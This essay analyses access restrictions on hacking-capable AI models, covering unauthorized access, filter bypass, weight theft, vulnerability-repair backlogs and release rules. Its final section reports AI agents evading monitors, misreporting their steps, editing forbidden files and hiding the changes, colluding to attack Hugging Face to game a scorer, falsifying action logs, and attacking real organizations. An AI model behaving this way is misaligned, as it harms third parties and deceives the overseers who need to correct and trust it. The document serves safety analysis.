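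If the group really avoided security prompts, a monitor that looks for dangerous requests would have found nothing. Checking who was connecting might have caught them anyway, since Anthropic had approved only about 50 organizations. *Anthropic Probes Alleged Unauthorized Access to AI Security Tool Mythos* (Underhill, 2026) quotes Shane Fry of RunSafe Security as saying the group got in "reportedly by just changing a model name." If so, the contractor's account could reach more models than the job required, and little more than an obscure address protected Mythos. Underhill recommends giving contractors minimal, time-limited access and making addresses harder to guess. Limiting access would help more, because one careless message can make an address public.

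Access restrictions can also fail through a vendor's own error. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how an evaluation partner's misconfigured tests connected Claude models to the open internet.

### Approved people and stolen accounts

David Lindner, chief information security officer at Contrast Security, thought a leak "was bound to happen." He argued that thousands of people probably had access through the companies in the program (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*).

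The arithmetic supports him. Suppose 200 organizations each give access to 25 people, which is Anthropic's current limit for its least restricted level. Let *q* be the chance that any one of these 5,000 people lets an outsider in during a year. If they act independently, the chance that at least one of them does so is

1 − (1 − *q*)⁵⁰⁰⁰

With *q* at 1 in 10,000, this comes to 39 percent. With *q* at 1 in 1,000, it is over 99 percent.

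Most people who share access would mean no harm. An engineer might lend a login to a colleague whose application is still pending, or a team might put its access key in a program that a dozen people can read. The developer then sees what looks like one approved user active at all hours. Limits on the number of seats can make this worse, because a team of 40 with 25 seats has a reason to share.

People can also change what they use the model for. A penetration tester might finish a contract and keep probing the client's systems. The forum member at the contractor seems to have done something similar on a small scale, by using permission to evaluate certain models to gain access to another one. Vetting at the start can't prevent this. A developer could ask users to renew their permission for each project, though this would annoy the honest majority.

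Someone who steals a vetted user's account gets that user's access. The physical keys that OpenAI now requires for individual members give little protection against a thief who controls a computer where the owner has already logged in, and none against an owner who runs requests for a friend.

The most serious allegation about an approved user concerns SK Telecom, a South Korean phone company that joined Project Glasswing in June. The Decoder, citing WIRED, reports that US officials became alarmed about the company's alleged ties to China and told Anthropic to cut off its access, which Anthropic did right away. SK Telecom denied having such ties. According to Tom's Hardware, it sold its roughly 6.6 percent stake in the state-owned carrier China Unicom in 2009 but still lists an interest of about $17 million in a joint venture with that carrier.

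Officials may have had a more specific concern, that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. One person familiar with the matter said the White House suspected this, according to *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026). It was unclear which group this was or how it got in, and Anthropic said the White House had not raised the subject in their talks about the export controls. Fortune (2026) reported a different version of the suspicion, that the group had used the method Amazon found for getting around Fable 5's filters. Better vetting might have kept the group from accessing Mythos, but only better filters would have stopped it from using the method Amazon found.

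The forecasting site FutureSearch estimated a roughly 20 percent chance that a China-linked entity got meaningful access before the June 12 order. It thought hackers were unlikely to have reached Mythos through SK Telecom, which had had the model for only about a week, although the company discovered in 2025 that suspected Chinese intruders had broken into its network. The estimate relies on public reports, and classified evidence could change it. From the public evidence, this looks more like a disagreement between Anthropic and the government about whom to trust than a proven failure of vetting. Still, a partner with intruders in its network, as SK Telecom had, can pass on access without knowing it.

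### When the public version's filters fail

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same model underneath, so vetting Mythos users protects people only as well as Fable's filters do. Anyone who got past all of those filters would have roughly what Anthropic gives vetted users, without proving their identity or signing an agreement.

Published figures on filters are easy to misread. Anthropic's best-known rate, the 99 percent or more that its new filter blocked in June, applies only to the one technique Amazon had reported, so it doesn't show how well the filter would block techniques nobody has reported yet. The bug bounty before Fable 5's launch was a broader test with a reassuring result, but AISI's progress toward a universal jailbreak counts against that result.

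A persistent user can get past a filter that blocks nearly all harmful requests. If the filter blocks 99 percent of them and each attempt is independent, the user has about a 10 percent chance of getting at least one answer within 10 attempts, 63 percent within 100, and 95 percent within 300. People also learn from failed attempts, so the real chances may be higher.

The developer can improve those odds by closing accounts. If it closes an account after 10 blocked requests, the same user would need ten or eleven accounts on average to get one answer. Free accounts are easy to replace, but accounts that each require a government ID and a live selfie are not, so identity checks and filters are stronger together than either is alone. However, a programmer whose harmless debugging keeps triggering the filter would also lose an account. A person should review such cases before the developer closes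 any account, but the review gives an attacker more time.

Someone also has to notice patterns of misuse across many requests, but customers with sensitive data don't want the developer to keep records. According to *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026), Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards are meant to address both needs by combining automated monitoring for misuse with zero data retention. This is a reasonable compromise for a bank, but if a victim discovers an attack months later, investigators will have less evidence than full records would have provided.

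### Stolen weights and copied answers

A developer can't cut off a thief who already has the weights, so almost all the protection has to come before the theft.

In October 2026, the security start-up Cathedral tested part of that protection without being asked. Its AI agent found a way into Anthropic's internal systems in under 12 hours and reached pay details, meeting notes and Slack messages. According to AiSeek's *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026), Anthropic said that it had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it and that it shut off the access the same day. Anthropic also said that the weights, source code and customers' conversations were untouched, so the separation between office systems and the model seems to have held. But an intruder could still read employees' messages, which may help in planning a second break-in.

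The size of a frontier model gives some protection against theft. The Financial Times reported industry estimates that Mythos has about 8 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. If each parameter takes up one byte, a thief would have to transfer 8 terabytes, which would take less than two hours at 10 gigabits per second but more than a week at 100 megabits per second. A developer that caps outgoing traffic from the computers holding the weights therefore has more time to notice the theft. The thief would then need dozens of advanced AI chips just to hold the model in memory, which is a much bigger obstacle for a criminal gang than for a government.

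A rival can copy part of a model's ability without stealing its weights, through distillation (training its own model on the original's answers). The copy improves mainly at the kinds of work the rival's questions cover and may remain weaker than the original. Albergotti mentioned distillation as one of the risks if the Chinese government had access to Mythos.

Restricting access makes it easier to notice a rival copying a model by collecting its answers. A rival that wants 10 million answers within 30 days would need about 334 accounts if each can send 1,000 requests a day. A company with millions of customers could easily miss those accounts, but they would stand out in a program with 200 members. So would a single member that suddenly sent hundreds of times its usual traffic.

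The public version is therefore easier to distill, even though Anthropic built a filter against distillation into Fable 5. The filter may miss a rival that spreads ordinary programming questions over many accounts. A model that gets better at programming often also gets better at finding software flaws, so the rival's model could gain some of the restricted ability from answers that each look harmless.

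### How long the ability stays scarce

Anthropic's restriction could only matter if Mythos Preview did things that attackers couldn't do with other tools, and people disputed from the start that it did. Sam Altman of OpenAI, which sells competing models, called the promotion of Mythos "fear-based marketing." In one independent test, all eight open-weight models identified a flaw that Anthropic had publicized as a Mythos discovery, including a small model that cost 11 cents per million tokens (short pieces of text). The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, reminded organizations without Glasswing access that existing frontier models found serious bugs almost everywhere people pointed them.

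Anthropic's own result from a test based on the Firefox browser also looks weaker on inspection. Mythos Preview ran its own code in 72.4 percent of attempts, but almost all of these successes relied on the same two bugs. Without those bugs, the rate fell below 5 percent.

In AISI's tests, however, Mythos Preview succeeded on 73 percent of expert-level hacking puzzles, according to the Cloud Security Alliance. It also did best on AISI's simulated network, ahead of Claude Opus 4.6, with GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.3 Codex tied behind them. AISI had no product to sell, and attacking its simulated network is closer to a real attack than a test on a single bug is. Recognizing a publicized flaw is also easier than discovering it, because the testers already know which program to look at. Mythos Preview was probably ahead, but its lead was small for spotting individual flaws and larger for attacks with many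 steps.

The lead was also temporary. Three dates give a rough idea of how long after April 7 the restriction could keep the ability scarce.

| Event | Time after April 7 | What attackers could get |
|---|---|---|
| General release of Claude Fable 5 | 2 months | A model of the same class, with filters |
| General release of GPT-5.6 Sol | 3 months | A strong rival model, with filters |
| Comparable models from many companies, as Anthropic predicted in June | 8 to 14 months | Similar abilities, possibly without safeguards |

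The first two releases didn't end the restriction, because an attacker still had to get past the filters. Releasing open weights would end it completely for any ability the open model has. Anthropic made the prediction itself and had reasons to skew it in either direction, since a long lead makes its model look impressive and a short one makes its program for defenders look urgent.

A restriction like the one on Mythos Preview therefore probably matters for several months, and perhaps a year for the hardest tasks. For easier tasks, it may not matter. When Anthropic examined the Amazon technique in June, the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could already write the exploit in question.

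Each ability becomes common within months, but a developer can keep its best model scarce for years because new models bring new abilities to withhold. OpenAI had such an ability to withhold in November, when GPT-6 Cyber developed working exploits for nearly six times as many Linux flaws as GPT-5.6 Sol.

### When a leaky restriction still helps

Supporters of restricted access can accept most of this and still defend it, because a restriction that some people get around may greatly reduce the number of capable attackers.

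Suppose each person who wants to misuse a model has a 5 percent chance of getting around the restriction, independently of the others.

| Would-be attackers | Average number who get access | Chance that at least one does |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 40% |
| 100 | 5 | 99.4% |
| 1,000 | 50 | Almost 100% |

The middle column matters most for extortion against hospitals, because fifty gangs with the model will do much less damage than a thousand, and the police and security companies have a better chance of keeping up with them. For an engineered virus, the last column matters most, because one success could be enough to cause a catastrophe. The restriction is nearly useless against a thousand determined people but helps considerably against ten. How much a leaky restriction helps against catastrophic misuse therefore depends on how many people would seriously attempt it, which nobody knows very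 well.

The table also overestimates how much harm restriction prevents, because the people who get through won't be a random 5 percent. Skilled attackers are better at stealing accounts and beating filters. If the 50 most skilled of the 1,000 would have caused half the damage without restrictions, keeping out the other 950 prevents only half of it. Restriction works best when most of the danger comes from people with little skill, because they depend on the model for what they can't do themselves and are the least able to get around the controls.

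Detection has to be very quick to limit how much an intruder can do. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked Mythos Preview to find serious flaws overnight and had complete, working exploits in the morning, according to The Next Web. At that speed, an intruder who keeps access for two weeks, as the Discord group reportedly did, could prepare many attacks. An intruder cut off on the first day, as Anthropic said happened with Cathedral, would have time for very few. The possibility of detection may also help somewhat. The Discord group said it stuck to building websites because it was afraid of being noticed.

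The developer also has to be able to withdraw access completely. When Anthropic switched off Mythos 5 for everyone in June, some early testers, including Cisco and the industrial security firm Dragos, still had the older Mythos Preview. The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, lost its access, according to *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026). There may have been good legal reasons for the difference, but a developer that wants to stop an intruder needs an up-to-date list of every version it hosts and everyone who can reach it, including contractors.

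Access restrictions stop working once somebody has copied the weights. The number of attackers then depends on how widely the thief shares the weights, and the developer has no accounts to monitor or close. The developer can still warn defenders of the theft, so that they stop counting on the months the restriction was supposed to give them. A company that has just had its most valuable asset stolen will be tempted to keep quiet, which is a good reason for the law to require that warning.

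## Using the time gained and deciding when to widen access

A restriction can prevent attacks while it lasts, but if people repair no flaws in the meantime, it only postpones the damage. The more flaws they repair, the more attacks the restriction can prevent after it ends.

Project Glasswing, Anthropic's program to give defenders a head start, is the best case for checking this because the company has published figures on it. The figures cover two efforts that secondary accounts often confuse. Glasswing's partners look for flaws in software they run or maintain, while Anthropic scans open-source projects and reports flaws to the maintainers, many of whom are volunteers.

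### What the partners repaired

Anthropic reported on May 22, 2026, that its roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of which were of high or critical severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. The latest release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times as many patches as usual.

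Anthropic did not say how many of the 10,000 flaws the partners had repaired, so outsiders can't calculate a repair rate. The company also chose these examples, which probably make the program look more successful than it was. Still, a head start is meant to allow repairs like the 271 that Mozilla made.

Partners can move quickly because they employ the people who fix their code. Customers of Claude Security, Anthropic's code-scanning product, had the same advantage. They patched over 2,100 flaws in the product's first three weeks using Claude Opus 4.7, which anyone could buy. Defenders could therefore make a good deal of progress without the restricted model.

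### The open-source scan

Open-source repairs have gone much more slowly. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a message to a security mailing list, gives the totals for reported and patched flaws as of May 22. By November, Anthropic (2026) had higher numbers at every step.

| Open-source scan | May 22 | November 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
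| Checked by people | 1,752 (only those the model rated high or critical) | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

By November, Anthropic had sent maintainers 3,225 flaws that had not gone through the outside check. Some of the maintainers had asked for all the findings.

Over those 164 days, the share of reported flaws with a patch rose from 6 percent to 12 percent, but the number still unpatched grew from 1,499 to 4,458. Anthropic reported about 149 flaws a week, and maintainers patched about 23. At 23 a week, maintainers would need almost four years to clear the backlog, even if Anthropic reported nothing new. Maintainers probably patch somewhat faster than this, because Anthropic misses some patches that they release without an announcement.

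### Doubts about the data

Bruce Schneier, who signed the open letter about Fable 5, distrusted the May figures. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) called it "weird" that maintainers had patched almost none of the flaws and suspected "something fishy about the data." He objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without seeing the details. He also said it was untrue that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws, but he gave no evidence, and the British government's tests suggest otherwise.

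Anthropic had already offered three explanations in its May update: maintainers were still early in the 90 days they normally get before a flaw becomes public, Anthropic was probably missing some patches, and maintainers had more reports than they could handle.

The first explanation is now weaker, because by November the 90 days had passed for every flaw reported in May. Even if all 629 patches were for those 1,596 flaws, 967 would still be unpatched, minus any that Anthropic had since withdrawn or merged. Overload looks like the main reason so many flaws remained unpatched.

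Schneier's complaint about secrecy is harder to settle, because publishing an unpatched flaw would help attackers. Anthropic partly addresses it with a public ledger of hashes. A hash is a short code computed from a document, and it changes if even one letter of the document does. Anthropic publishes the hash of each finding first and the details once the disclosure period ends, so anyone can check that the company hasn't rewritten the finding in between. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains how. The method can't show that a flaw was serious or that a cheaper model would have missed it. It also depends on regular updates, and Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found that the ledger had not been updated from May until shortly before his post in September.

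Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that tracks software flaws, counted only 217 fixes in the ledger and called the result "a staggering failure" in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). His count is lower than Anthropic's 629, possibly because the ledger omits details until a flaw's disclosure period ends. He also compared the 217 fixes with all 37,966 findings, most of which are unchecked guesses.

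Anthropic defines a duplicate in the ledger as a finding that matches another of its own findings. Duplicates rose from 2 to 1,670 in two months, which Garrity also misread, taking it as a sign that other people were finding and fixing the same flaws first. Anthropic had been counting some flaws twice, and it lowered three of its totals in November after noticing.

He also reports that attackers had used two of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws he could trace to Anthropic. Perhaps most of these flaws were never much use to an attacker, or perhaps maintainers fixed them in time. Glasswing would be less important in the first case and a success in the second, but we can't tell which is true from the count alone.

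Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer program curl, has had a worse experience than Anthropic's averages suggest. He received 45 reports from the company, and of the 34 he had assessed, 19 weren't vulnerabilities and six were minor, according to Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. Anthropic had not responded to Poireault's request for comment by publication. The company says that 94.2 percent of its reviewed findings are real, but that figure covers only findings its outside security firms have checked, and it includes real bugs that someone had already reported or that a maintainer won't bother to fix.

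### Why repairs took so long

A model can now find a flaw in a few hours, but people do almost all the work afterwards. One of six outside firms reproduces the flaw, judges how serious it is, checks whether a fix already exists and writes a report. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) says the company had reviewed only about 6,000 of 29,000 candidate flaws because it didn't have enough people to check them.

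The maintainer then has to understand the cause, write a fix that doesn't break anything else, test it on different systems and tell everyone who depends on the code. In May, serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. They were also sorting through many worthless AI-written reports, and the Cloud Security Alliance notes that curl closed its public bug bounty because of such reports.

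A patch protects nobody until people install it. Operators of power grids and medical devices may update their systems only every few months or years, because an update can require a shutdown or a new safety certification.

Anthropic's new scanning service lets maintainers request a scan and check the results themselves. This relieves the shortage of reviewers at Anthropic but gives more work to maintainers, who were already behind. From the start, the company also spent far more on partners' use of the model than on open-source security groups. More money for maintainers would probably have improved safety more than another 10,000 findings.

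The time available is also shrinking. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (November 16, 2026) cut the period before the company publishes a flaw from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others, starting with reports made in 2027. Anthropic reasoned that a bug one model can find is increasingly likely to be found by another, so a flaw no longer stays private for months. It will allow longer for software that is hard to update, such as critical infrastructure. In the same notice, it disclosed that some serious flaws had remained unpublished even after the old deadline.

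The restriction made companies that repair their own code somewhat safer, but for open-source software it has so far mostly produced a long list of flaws to fix. Anthropic never made general release depend on repairs. While software flaws were still unfixed, it released Fable 5 in June once it trusted its safeguards.

### A rule for widening access

A developer that wants to use a restriction well should decide what it is waiting for before it admits anyone. Each stage needs a question, and the question determines how long the stage should last, how much use it needs and what result would be good enough. An invented rule for a model that is good at hacking might look like this:

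| Group to admit next | Question to answer first | Minimum evidence | Result needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 vetted security firms | Can the first 50 partners repair flaws about as fast as they find them? | 8 weeks of use | Partners repair half of the confirmed serious flaws within 30 days |
| Individual security workers | Does monitoring catch approved users who misuse the model? | 12 weeks and 60 planted attempts | Monitoring catches all 60 |
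| The public, with filters | Do the filters resist people who try to beat them? | 1,000 hours of attacks by outsiders | No universal jailbreak, and fewer than 1 in 100 harmless requests blocked |

The eight weeks leave time to complete a 30-day repair period for flaws that partners find in the first month. A minimum amount of use also matters, because the developer would learn nothing from three months in which nobody tried anything.

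In the second row, hired testers pose as approved users and attempt misuse, because the behavior of honest users reveals little about what dishonest users would do. If monitoring catches all 60 attempts, then by the rule of three it misses no more than about 5 percent, at least for the kinds of misuse the testers tried.

The first row measures how quickly partners repair flaws, rather than what share of all known flaws they have repaired. If it measured the share, each new flaw a better model found would move partners further from the target. The open-source maintainers would not have been ready in June under either measure. They might not be ready next June either, and by then other companies may have released similar models.

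A rule for widening access also needs a deadline for the decision. Otherwise a restriction can outlast its purpose, as the waiting period in iPLEDGE did for more than two years after the FDA decided to drop it. If the evidence is still unclear by the deadline, the developer could widen hosted access a little, since it can reverse that step, but it should not publish the weights while the evidence remains unclear.

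Somebody also needs the authority to refuse wider access. An executive whose bonus depends on the launch is a poor choice, and so is anyone who depends on that executive for information. A refusal should stand until there is new evidence, and the company should record it, even if it publishes the reasons later.

Finally, staff should practice withdrawing access. They could switch off one group's access for an hour, without warning the engineers, and time how long the last account takes to stop working. OpenAI needed about a day to restore the old GPT-4o for everyone. That delay may be tolerable when the problem is a chatbot that flatters users, but an intruder with a hacking model could do a lot of damage in a day.

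### What the companies publish

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies with published safety policies for frontier models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. When METR first compared such policies in 2024, every one it studied used capability thresholds. These thresholds help a company decide how much protection a model needs, but they are less useful for deciding whether to extend access from 200 organizations to 2,000 after two months of use.

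To learn how companies decide when to widen access, outsiders have to look at what they say about particular programs. Anthropic and OpenAI both give applicants a lot of information about how to get access to their hacking models. But neither company's announcements of these programs specify in advance what results would lead it to admit the next group or close an access level. Google DeepMind's paper on technical safety recommends staged deployment as a general method but gives no schedule for any particular model.

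Anthropic once promised to stop training models that crossed certain danger thresholds. It replaced this with a less firm commitment to implement safeguards, publish its evaluations and explain how it was handling risks, as described in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. The company argued that the world could end up less safe if one developer paused while less careful ones went ahead.

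A developer can write a release rule for one model a few weeks before launch, when it knows what the model can do, and leave the rule unchanged until that model's release is complete. Flexibility is more useful over longer periods, because a company that fixes its thresholds two years early may find that they measure the wrong thing, and it will then either follow a bad rule or break a public promise.

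### The pause of November 2026

On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive disclosed that the company had "recently paused the general release of new frontier models" and delayed some launches. He wrote that its misuse classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require." The disclosure appeared in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which mainly proposed legislation but also described steps Anthropic had taken by itself.

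Several reporters confused this with a separate delay Amodei announced in the same essay, of at least six weeks in training Anthropic's next model. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, gave six weeks as the length of the release delay, although the passage he quoted contains no end date. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, correctly described a pause on general release.

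This is one of the few known cases where a developer stopped releases because its safeguards fell short, rather than because a model had misbehaved in tests, as GPT-6.1 Astra did. The pause also makes sense because Fable's filters have to improve whenever the underlying model does.

The pause will end when the classifiers reach Anthropic's standard. When Amodei announced the pause, he didn't say what share of attacks the classifiers must stop, how long they must withstand outsiders' attempts to beat them, or how many harmless requests they may block. If Anthropic said next week that it had met the standard, outsiders couldn't check the claim. They had the same problem when the company released Fable 5.

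Some outsiders may be able to check. Anthropic has given evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture what it calls "employee-like access." If they can see the test results for the new classifiers and publish their conclusions, those conclusions would be strong evidence. Everyone else can attack the filters on models already on sale, but not the ones Anthropic is preparing for unreleased models. Anthropic could fix most of this by publishing the target now and the results when it resumes.

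### The pressure to widen early

A company that holds back a finished model has already paid to train it but earns nothing from public access to it. Anthropic now also has public shareholders, having joined the stock market on November 19 after raising $81 billion in the largest public offering on record, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026).

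*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's shares rose about 7 percent when the market opened after Amodei announced the delay. One morning's trading is weak evidence that investors will tolerate a delay, since they may have liked something else in the essay or expected the delay to be short. Investor pressure to release the model would be much stronger after two quarters of customers leaving for a rival.

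Suppose Anthropic withholds a model and a rival releases an equally capable one with weak filters. Attackers and honest customers can both use the rival's model, so Anthropic's restraint prevents little harm and deprives the public of little, but Anthropic loses sales. The company therefore has a strong reason to release when its decision matters least to everyone else. If it expects a rival to launch in a month, it will be tempted to release now, even though that month may be the only time when waiting would protect anyone.

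Amodei thinks competition can also encourage responsible practices, which he calls a "Race to the Top." When people accept a job at Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This is plausible for practices that are cheap to copy. A rival can add outside evaluators for the price of some office space and legal work, but copying an open-ended pause could cost it billions. Amodei admits that the strategy works best for the leading company and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

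A law could remove the disadvantage by holding every developer to the same standard. Amodei wants one that blocks the training or release of models whose safety measures haven't kept up with their abilities, and he suggested that the federal testing center could decide when a pause is warranted. In another essay, he compared this with aviation rules and wrote that the release of a model that fails should be "blocked or reversed." Someone outside the company could then stop a release, although the leading developers could probably pay for the testing more easily than smaller ones.

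Restricting access also harms those left without the model, and they are hard to count. One bank in Project Glasswing used Mythos Preview to help stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million, and a bank without access might have lost the money. Anthropic expanded the program to about 200 organizations in June. It estimated then that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced hacking tools to defend themselves, so the program had reached fewer than one in 500 of them.

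How much a delay hurts depends on what the developer withholds. If its filters for hacking aren't ready, it can still sell a version that sends those requests to an older model, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, and most customers will hardly notice. Withholding the whole model makes sense when the filters are too weak to keep hacking requests away from it, which is roughly what Anthropic said about its classifiers in November. Every customer then loses something with each extra week, so the company has good reason to put its best engineers on the filters. According to Nolan, Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and more than 100 others are following.

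## How autonomy changes the comparison

Restricting access to a model reduces harm only when the harm depends on who uses it. A model that just answers questions can't hurt anyone until somebody asks it something, so a developer can control much of the danger by controlling who asks. An agent with a network connection and several hours to work can damage the computers of people who have never heard of it, whether a criminal, a customer or the developer's own tester started it. Restricting access also doesn't limit how many copies the developer runs, since a company with no customers can run 10,000 copies of an agent.

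### Danger before a public release

METR's January 2025 essay *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* argued, when there was little evidence for it, that a company can endanger everyone else merely by possessing a powerful model or using it privately. Companies' safety policies at the time concentrated on testing models before public release. METR thought this approach made sense for cars and toys, where the main danger is to the customer.

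METR described three ways a model could lead to harm before its release. Someone might steal the weights, employees might secretly misuse the model, or an agent working inside the company might pursue a goal nobody intended, for example by sabotaging research or copying its own weights to outside computers. A test just before launch does little to prevent theft and comes too late to prevent the other two.

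The risk of theft also makes training harder to undo than a release, because somebody can steal the weights for as long as they exist, even after the developer stops all use of the model.

METR wanted companies to forecast a model's abilities before training it, and to test for dangerous abilities before wide internal use at the latest. It also wanted them to secure their existing weights before building more powerful models, monitor how their own staff use the models, and publish how they make these decisions. Researchers who study dangerous pathogens already have to take precautions long before anyone uses their work.

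One could object that the launch still matters most, because it takes a model from employees, whom the company knows and can watch, to millions of strangers. METR accepts much of this. It agrees that testing before release can prevent many harms, including outsiders' use of a model for cybercrime, and is probably necessary. Its argument supports adding earlier checks but not dropping the later ones.

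The case for openness is weaker. METR thinks the public deserves to know about dangerous abilities in unreleased models, but it admits that secrecy gives some protection. If a company announces that its model can break into banks, thieves also learn that the model is worth stealing.

The July 2026 incidents suggested another objection, which is that testing a model can itself be dangerous. Testers often run a model without its usual safeguards, and if they test earlier, they run it when they know least about it. METR's essay covers theft, internal use and training as sources of danger, but not testing.

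### Employees as the first stage

A year later, Anthropic did roughly what METR had recommended. Anthropic used to let employees use a new model version as soon as tests during training suggested it was ready. With Claude Mythos Preview, it first kept the model out of its agentic tools for 24 hours while a small group ran about a dozen kinds of checks at once. For example, security specialists tried to get the model to steal its own weights or the company's most important cryptographic keys, and it refused.

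The group found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals, but the model was better than its predecessor at completing hidden side tasks without alerting a monitor, and it sometimes reported steps it hadn't carried out. Research leaders reviewed the findings and approved the model. Wide internal use began on February 24, 2026, six weeks before Anthropic announced it.

Anthropic then observed a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all with early versions. One version posted internal code on a public website against the user's wishes. Another, asked to stop one evaluation, stopped every similar evaluation that other staff were running. A third changed files it had no permission to edit and kept the changes out of the project's history. Anthropic admitted it hadn't known how risky these versions were when it gave them to its staff.

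Much of what the review missed was too rare to find reliably in a short test. Anthropic's monitoring found attempts to get around restrictions in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of the model's outputs, and clear cover-ups in fewer than one in a million coding sessions. By the rule of three, testers need about 30,000 outputs for a 95 percent chance of seeing behavior that occurs once in 10,000. For behavior that occurs once in a million sessions, they need about three million sessions, which a small group can't run in a day. Anthropic also found that giving so few people access had reduced the variety of situations the model encountered. Limited releases to outside customers have the same weakness.

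Employees also tend to give a better model more freedom. Anthropic considered Mythos Preview both its best-aligned model so far and the one that probably posed the greatest alignment risk. It compared the model to an experienced mountain guide, who is more careful than a novice but leads clients up more dangerous mountains.

The first stage of access may be the most dangerous for harm that a model causes unprompted. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report argues that a misaligned model is less likely to cause a catastrophe when customers use it than when the company itself does. At the time, only Anthropic's staff could use its most capable model.

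The company has since gone further than a 24-hour check. Johnson quotes Amodei as writing that it had "delayed full internal deployment of a frontier model" and limited the model's use while it strengthened monitoring. Amodei named no model and gave no dates in that passage, so outsiders can't tell how long the limits lasted or what ended them.

Outside assessors have begun to examine internal use separately. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR assess the risk from agents working inside their companies over one month. Such an assessment can cover models with no launch date, which a review tied to each release would miss.

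### Attacks that began in a test

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. The test used tens of thousands of agents, including copies of GPT-5.6 Sol and of an unreleased model, and each agent was supposed to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, the website where developers share AI models. These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), an inquiry by researchers from METR and Redwood Research.

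Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible because of a mistake in the test, and they looked for ways to get a passing score anyway. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked. In their written reasoning, the agents assumed that the scorer would check whether they had reached the answer in the intended way. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never included that check.

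Some of the agents also recognized in their reasoning that the attack was outside their assignment, but joined in anyway. In about 7 percent of the transcripts the investigators evaluated, an agent had falsified the record of its own actions, though only on a small scale.

Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI to review more than a thousand very long transcripts. They left much of the analysis to AI agents they called "often-unreliable," some of the activity was missing from their data, and OpenAI could redact their report. The exact numbers may be wrong, but the outline of events is clear.

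The agents began exchanging messages on July 8. The next day, OpenAI moved Sol from limited preview to general release. The attack on Hugging Face started on July 11. OpenAI had been careful about which outsiders could use Sol, and none of them were involved in the attack.

After OpenAI disclosed the attack, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organizations. The models were supposed to attack fictional companies on a closed network. Their instructions said they were offline, but a misunderstanding with an outside testing firm had left an internet connection open.

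| Model | What happened | Response to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Took login details and reached several hundred rows of an organization's data | Recognized in all four runs that the system was real, and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems, then used credentials stolen from a security company | Considered that the internet might be real, then concluded that it was in a simulation |
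| Unreleased research model | Broke into a company's internet-facing application | Concluded that the target was real, and stopped |

The two organizations that Anthropic had reached hadn't noticed the break-ins. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe.

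Anthropic considers the first three incidents closer to an operational failure than a training failure, because it had told the models something false. This is a fair defense of the third model and a partial defense of Mythos 5, but hardly a defense of Opus 4.7, which recognized that it was attacking a real organization and kept going.

The UK's AISI had a similar problem without any misconfiguration. It deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, as it normally did for hacking tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organizations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes one case in which the model used fake accounts to pressure a real developer into approving malicious code. AISI no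 longer gives models internet access by default in these tests.

These incidents are a problem for people who favor prediction, because testing is supposed to happen before anyone is in danger. Anthropic ran its tests without the safeguards it puts on public models, and says those safeguards would have blocked what happened. If so, the tests were more dangerous to these organizations than a public release of the same model would have been.

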